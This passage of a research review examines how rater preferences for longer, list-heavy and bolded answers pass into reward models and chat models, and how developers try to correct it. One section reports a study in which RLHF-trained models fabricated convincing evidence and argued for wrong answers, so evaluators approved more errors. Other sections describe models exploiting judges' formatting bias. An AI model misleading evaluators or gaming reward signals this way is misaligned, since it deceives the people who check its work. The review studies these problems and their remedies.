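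The same calculation as for Theta gives a much higher threshold. Taking both differences at face value, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, they would add 4.5 percentage points. The *HoT* paper argues that highlights still help in practice because AI models are usually right. But overall accuracy counts rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. Someone checking the dose of a medicine is mostly trying to avoid accepting a wrong answer, and highlights made that mistake more common.

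Students had up to two minutes per answer and, with highlights, used less than half of that on average, so the time limit doesn't explain why they missed errors. This is some of the best evidence that emphasis alone can mislead people who are trying to judge accuracy. Bold text, which predicted votes on compar:IA, may have a similar effect. But ordinary bold text doesn't link facts in the question to where the answer uses them, so its effect could be weaker, or could depend on how well the model chooses what to emphasize.

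### Saved effort as a benefit

Saving time doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to show how several AI models had reasoned about a problem. One gave 12 solutions in full with a count of their final answers, and another gave the transcript of a debate between models. The third was a diagram that merged matching steps and showed how many solutions contained each one. Eighteen student volunteers worked through six problems, two in each format. They had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the step at which the competing answers diverged.

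| Display | Correct | Median time per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Full solutions and vote count | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 students said they would prefer the diagram in future. Someone who checked 20 problems with the diagram instead of the full solutions would save about 34 minutes and understand about as much. Researchers who measured only comprehension would have found no basis for the students' preference and might have attributed it to a mistaken shortcut.

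With only 36 problems per format, the study could have missed a difference in comprehension of ten points or more. The diagram also leaves out repeated material, so its advantage may come from having less to read rather than from its layout. The result therefore supports condensing a long text at least as much as adding visual structure.

The order of an explanation can also affect how well people understand it without changing reading time much. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), 122 people read explanations of recommendations in four different orders. They answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own way of interpreting recommendations, compared with 64% to 73% for the other three. Median viewing times were between 38 and 42 seconds for all four orders. In one of the four situations, however, people did slightly better with an order that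 an AI model had chosen from a profile of them (78%) than with the order that followed their own way of interpreting recommendations (73%).

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see the same AI answer as a list or as prose and then tested their understanding or decisions. The closest experiments varied highlighting, order or the amount of text. A test of lists against prose would need to record whether people read the answer, because if most people skip it, both formats will seem equally good. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study that presented the same information as highlights in a table, as a bar chart, or as full text. Participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail.

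The experiment should also report time, errors and satisfaction separately, which Morkes and Nielsen's single usability score did not. The number of readers it needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about:

readers per version = 15.7 / d²

If lists help as much as tables did in Brick and colleagues' trial while readers could still see the summary (0.39 standard deviations), a study would need about 100 readers per version to detect the effect. If the effect is as small as the one tables had six weeks later (0.12), it would need about 1,100 per version. Asking each reader afterwards to choose between the two versions would show whether the people who prefer lists are the ones who learn more from them.

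### Doctors' choices and their safety ratings

Most studies that record both preferences and outcomes don't alter the length or formatting of the answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent one, analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which at least 736 clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem.

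Winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones. Long answers received a failing score for harmlessness more often than short ones (50% against 23%). But answers to long case descriptions also failed more often than answers to short descriptions (37% against 22%), so difficult cases may lead models both to write more and to make more mistakes, as difficult programming questions may have done in the tutoring data.

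Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between a model's popularity and its safety as negative, and report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures of harmlessness. But in the figures they list for 12 models, the correlation between preference scores and failure rates is about −0.06, which is practically zero. The comparison would be unreliable anyway, because the models didn't all face the same cases. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, for which 87% of accuracy ratings were failures.

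A fairer test compares two answers to the same question. For about 5,160 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also scored both answers.

| | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the two answers' harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time, and when accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. The paper's title is right that the preferred answer often isn't safer, but clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as less safe. Length and presentation could most easily decide the vote when the scores were equal, and in those cases choosing the longer answer did no harm that the clinician had noticed.

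These numbers may overstate how good the clinicians' votes were. The same person voted and scored the answers, so a good overall impression could have raised both, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of the crowd workers in their study. Independent experts who only scored the answers might have found more cases in which the winner was less safe. The scores also measure doctors' opinions of the answers, not patient outcomes.

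The paper also reports that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) explain votes slightly better than safety features (accuracy and harmlessness). The surface features scored 0.588 and the safety features 0.551, on a scale where 0 means the features don't help predict votes and 1 means they predict them perfectly. But clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and a doctor needs both, so treating them as mere presentation is misleading. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups largely explain the same votes. Clinicians often found the same answers clear, complete and accurate.

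### Programmers' preferences and finished work

Success is easier to measure objectively in programming, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In an early study of this kind, *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. Others used models that are now far out of date, through either a chat window or suggestions that appeared as they typed. The researchers treated accepting a suggestion or copying code from the chat as a sign of preference, and afterwards asked how helpful the AI had been. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

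| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People's preferences matched how helpful they said each model was, but not how much time it saved. They liked CodeLlama-34b least, although they finished tasks about a minute faster with it. Their comments suggest they disliked it because its suggestions often ignored the code they had already written and its chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models' replies. These annoyances seem to have affected people's opinions more than their work.

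The mismatch depends on a single model, though, and could be due to chance. Only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and the difference in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models was not. No model clearly increased the number of tasks people finished. The study is therefore stronger evidence that preference and performance can diverge than that they usually diverge.

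How often programmers kept suggested code was a better guide to the time they saved than how often they first accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues checked the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds after people accepted a suggestion, and found that suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Those two models also saved programmers more time than CodeLlama-7b did. Ratings of ordinary answers might also improve if people gave them later, since someone who has tried to follow repair instructions knows more about them than someone who has just read them.

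This study did not vary length or formatting, but some participants complained that long replies slowed them down. One wanted the chat assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only". Even accurate information can get in the way, as it did for this programmer, who wanted working code and had to search for it.

### Approval of wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (not the *CHEEMS* team) tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after it has trained on human approval, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model to train a chat model. The researchers asked people to judge small models' answers from before and after this training. In one task, 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage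 was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

Training made evaluators approve the models' output more often but barely made it more correct. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output.

| Source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
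| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple tests of programs, used in place of human judgments | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases were 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgments and put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests on them.

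The time limits could still have contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators with only three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument and the evidence it quoted. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. People with time to read the passage might have caught much of this. The study didn't vary length or formatting, so it can't show whether either made the wrong answers more persuasive.

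However, giving the people who supply the training data more time did not prevent the problem. The evaluators whose judgments provided the first reward had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet training on their judgments raised approval of wrong answers about as much as training on votes from Chatbot Arena did.

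## What training does with the preference, and how to correct for it

Training can give a model a stronger formatting habit than the raters' choices called for. If raters choose a list over the same content in prose 60% of the time, the reward model scores the list about 0.4 higher, but how often the chat model then writes lists also depends on the penalty for moving away from its starting version. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for where this training would end if it worked perfectly. For two versions that differ only in format, it reduces to:

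odds of a list after training = odds before training × e^(d / β)

Here d is the list's advantage in score and β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result for a model that starts out using lists in 27% of its answers.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Raters choose lists 60% of the time | Raters choose lists 69% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 95% | More than 99% |

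With a weak penalty (a small β), training turns a mild preference into something the model does in nearly every answer. Real training usually stops before this point. Values of β aren't comparable between projects, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Whether 95% is too many depends on whether the 60% reflects differences between readers or between questions. If six readers in ten prefer a list for every question, a model that always writes lists gives the majority what it wants. But if lists suit only six questions in ten, and the reward model has learned only the average preference, the other four will get lists too. This can happen regardless of why raters chose lists.

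### How little data a reward model needs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied how people's preference for formatting gets into trained models. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winners also contained bold text and lists more often. GPT-4 mostly favored the same features, but more strongly, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. A developer who uses an AI judge to label training data may therefore add preferences that people don't have.

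The researchers then tested how many examples it takes to create a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and deleted the examples containing the format they wanted to study. They took answers with lists, removed the list formatting, and paired each original with its plain version, always labeling the list version as better. They mixed a small number of these pairs into the data and trained a reward model. They did the same with bold text. The table shows how often each reward model gave the formatted version the higher score in 200 test pairs that differed only in format.

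| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text scored higher | List scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The data contained at most 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. For lists, about 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

These pairs made the preference unusually easy to learn. The two answers in each pair differed only in format, and the formatted one always won. Zhang and colleagues had also deleted any examples that might have taught the opposite. In ordinary data, the answers also differ in content, and the formatted one often loses. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model can learn such a preference, but not how strong a preference ordinary data would produce.

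Another result from the same study is better evidence on that question. When Zhang and colleagues kept the formatted examples in UltraFeedback and added none of their own, the reward model scored bold text higher in 89% of test pairs and lists higher in 92.5%, although UltraFeedback's labels favored formatting less than those in the other collections they examined.

Part of the explanation is that a reward model is more consistent than a person. Someone who slightly prefers lists will still choose prose fairly often. A reward model that adds even 0.1 to the score of every list will rank the list above the prose whenever their content is equal. The 92.5% therefore measures how consistently the reward model favored lists, and the weight it gave them could still be small. But that consistency matters in training because it pushes the chat model toward lists on question after question.

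### Why layout changes faster than content

Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both added preferences to train a chat model in three ways. Two used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the one-round version, the reward model ranked the starting model's answers to all 60,000 prompts. In the three-round version, the chat model wrote new answers after each 20,000 prompts. The third method, PPO, is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table also includes two models that other researchers trained from the same starting point without the injected examples.

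| Chat model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Math test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Other researchers' DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 82.1% | 64.0% |
| Other researchers' PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

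Three rounds of training doubled the share of answers with lists and raised the share with bold text from almost none to more than a quarter. Scores on the math and coding tests moved by less than four points, but comparing them with the formatting changes is a little unfair because the training wasn't designed to improve math or coding. The other researchers' models changed in much the same way, so the injected examples weren't necessary for this effect. The three-round model's length-adjusted win rate, as scored by an AI judge, also rose from 10% to 33%, which may reflect better answers, better-looking answers, or both.

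The number of training rounds mattered more than the number of examples. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the three-round model formatted its answers in about the same way as the one-round model did after 60,000. In each later round, the model's answers already had more formatting at the start, and the reward model again scored the most formatted ones higher.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formatting is easier to exploit because it is easier to change than the quality of an answer. For example, if a model uses lists in 27% of its answers, at least one of five attempts will have a list 79% of the time (1 − 0.73^5). If it gets a difficult fact right only 2% of the time, at least one of five attempts will be correct about 10% of the time. Training can only reward what the model produces, so it has far more opportunities to reward the list. The habit of writing lists also works for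 thousands of questions, while each new fact helps with only a few.

Developers can get a similar effect without further training by having a model write several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. As Zhang and colleagues increased the number of answers to choose from, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists from 57% to 64%.

The paper also gives two examples in which formatting reversed a judgment about content. In each, GPT-4 switched to the answer it had rejected after the researchers added bold text to it, and in one case a list as well. These were selected examples with an AI judge, so they show that such reversals happen, but not how often or whether people would make them.

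### Changing the rating task

If rating conditions cause the preference, the obvious remedy is to give raters more time, fewer comparisons, and separate questions about accuracy and clarity. But at the same hourly pay, doubling the time per pair halves the number of pairs a developer can afford. And in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study, the people supplying the training data had unlimited time, yet the model still got more wrong answers approved.

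The best evidence on giving each rater fewer comparisons comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their raters judged only a few pairs each and mostly rejected the wordier version, but still chose the list. Shorter sessions may therefore reduce a preference for padding, but they are unlikely to remove the preference for lists.

The evidence on rating each quality separately is mixed. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided which answer won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why its labels favored formatting less. They also tested ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. It scored the answer with a list higher in only 50.5% of pairs, but the answer with bold text higher in 98%. The reward model they trained on UltraFeedback strongly favored both lists and bold text.

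Separate questions about each quality may help human raters less than they help an AI judge, because a good overall impression can raise a person's ratings of every quality. A developer could check for this by asking people to rate a list and the same facts rewritten as a paragraph. The list may deserve a higher score for clarity, but a higher score for accuracy must be a mistake, and the size of that difference shows how much the format affected their judgment of the facts.

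### When the format helps, or when everyone shares the mistake

If a format helps readers, training it out of a model makes the answers worse. A developer who removed all tables would lose the gain in comprehension that Brick and colleagues found. A better correction would teach the model when to use a format. For example, raters could compare lists with prose separately for instructions, comparisons and arguments, so that the reward model learns a different preference for each.

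If raters and end users share a mistaken shortcut, developers need to train and test models on outcomes. Measuring outcomes is expensive because detecting an effect as large as the one for tables takes about 200 readers, while a preference dataset often has only one to three votes per pair. Outcome tests are therefore more practical for general questions, such as whether lists help people follow instructions, than for labeling every pair in a training set.

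A model can also learn to exploit a weak outcome measure, as in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment with simple tests of programs. It could similarly exploit a comprehension quiz by learning to repeat the facts most likely to appear in it.

### Removing length from a benchmark score

In 2024 several of the AlpacaFarm researchers published a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They hadn't corrected for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. But once the benchmark had a public ranking, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

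In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the researchers predicted each of the judge's choices with this formula:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + c × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + question)

The "model" term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the "question" term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less as the length gap grows. After estimating the terms, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate.

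The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Before it, telling the baseline GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against its own ordinary answers between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favor longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favored length even more than they did.

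But the correction can also raise the scores of bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% because the formula attributed the losses to length. Limiting how much it could attribute to length reduced the win rate to 12.2%. The correction applies only to the benchmark, so it doesn't change what any reward model has learned.

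### Correcting the reward model itself

The simplest way to correct a reward model is to delete the training pairs that contain formatting, but lists are so common that this removed 57% of Zhang and colleagues' data. They also tried training a reward model with two scores, one meant to capture quality and the other format. The two scores were trained together to fit the preference labels, and the training procedure discouraged any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or number of list items. A developer can then ignore the format score. The last column of the table averages four categories in RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer. It excludes pairs in which formatting could reveal which answer is better.

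| Reward model | Bold text scored higher | List scored higher | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Separate score for format | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Using separate scores removed almost all of the preference for formatting, with no apparent drawback. But where lists help readers, as they might in a set of instructions, this correction removes a useful signal.

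Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as a list, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then retrained reward models on these pairs to teach them that the feature doesn't make an answer better. Across five features, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

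Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is about five pairs in 100, so it may be partly chance, but there is good reason to expect it. The reward models had already favored structured answers about as often as people did. In the new pairs, the answer with the added list always lost, so retraining could only push the models away from lists. Adding lists to some winning answers as well might have avoided this.

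### When one habit replaces another

Removing one preference can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. They tested two penalty strengths and no penalty, repeating each version four times. With the stronger penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

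Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers, because shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the answer. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked.

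A length penalty could also encourage flattery, because flattering replies may be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 AI replies to Reddit users who had described a conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the researchers found no clear increase in flattery in their training experiment.

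Formatting may be another example. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several unrelated biases. After the retraining, the model scored the list higher in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%, and the bold text higher in 77.5%, down from 95.5%.

A length correction can also appear to work on average but fail among answers to the same question, which matters more because training compares those answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the part of a score that length predicts. Across all questions together, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of those four did so more strongly than they had favored either longer or shorter answers before.

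The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting preferences like these and found that none had enough evidence to show its correction worked without side effects. They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the same corrected reward model can affect different starting models differently. They recommended training at least two models with the corrected scores, then checking the new answers for quality, length, confidence and flattery. For a correction to formatting, it would make sense to also check for lists, headers and bold text, and to add a comprehension test. Even then, the developer would know only about the side effects it had measured.

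### What developers tell their models

Developers can also change a model's habits with written instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude apps, which is the text Claude receives at the start of every conversation. These instructions don't apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), so companies that build on Claude have to write their own.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) tells Claude to use lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough parts that they "help with clarity". Otherwise, Claude should use only as much formatting as clarity requires. It should avoid formatting in personal or emotional chats, because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. It should never use bullets to decline a request, because the extra care of writing prose "helps soften the blow". Anthropic also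 asks for answers that are brief enough not to overwhelm people and that balance completeness with being quick to scan.

The previous version was stricter and told Claude to write reports, documents and explanations without bullets unless the user had asked for a list or ranking, according to *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026). Breunig, who writes about AI, thinks this rule was partly to blame for what he saw as terrible writing, in which Claude packed short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. If he is right, Claude still wrote in list-like points after the rule removed the bullets, and readers lost the layout that had made those points easy to see. But this is one writer's impression, and he didn't test whether readers found the paragraphs harder to understand.

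OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. The first draft (OpenAI, 2024) asked for answers that were "thorough but efficient". When OpenAI announced a later version, it described its style guidance, including on bullet points, as a way to ensure "clarity and usability". Unlike a system prompt, the document guides training itself, but OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models don't fully follow it yet. The list of changes to the document that OpenAI published in August 2026 does not mention formatting (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

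Both companies therefore treat formatting as helpful in some answers and not in others, which fits the evidence better than a general preference for or against lists. Their stated reasons are clarity, ease of use and tone, and these documents cite no measurements of whether readers understand more. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) suggests in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt is often a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. If so, the repeated instructions to limit lists are a sign that training had produced more of them than Anthropic wanted.

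Instructions like these would be easy to test. A developer could randomly assign users to receive answers written under either the stricter or the looser rule on bullets, then compare how well the two groups answered questions about what they had read. Because the same model would write both sets of answers, the difference would measure the effect of the rule, including the effect of any dense paragraphs it produced.
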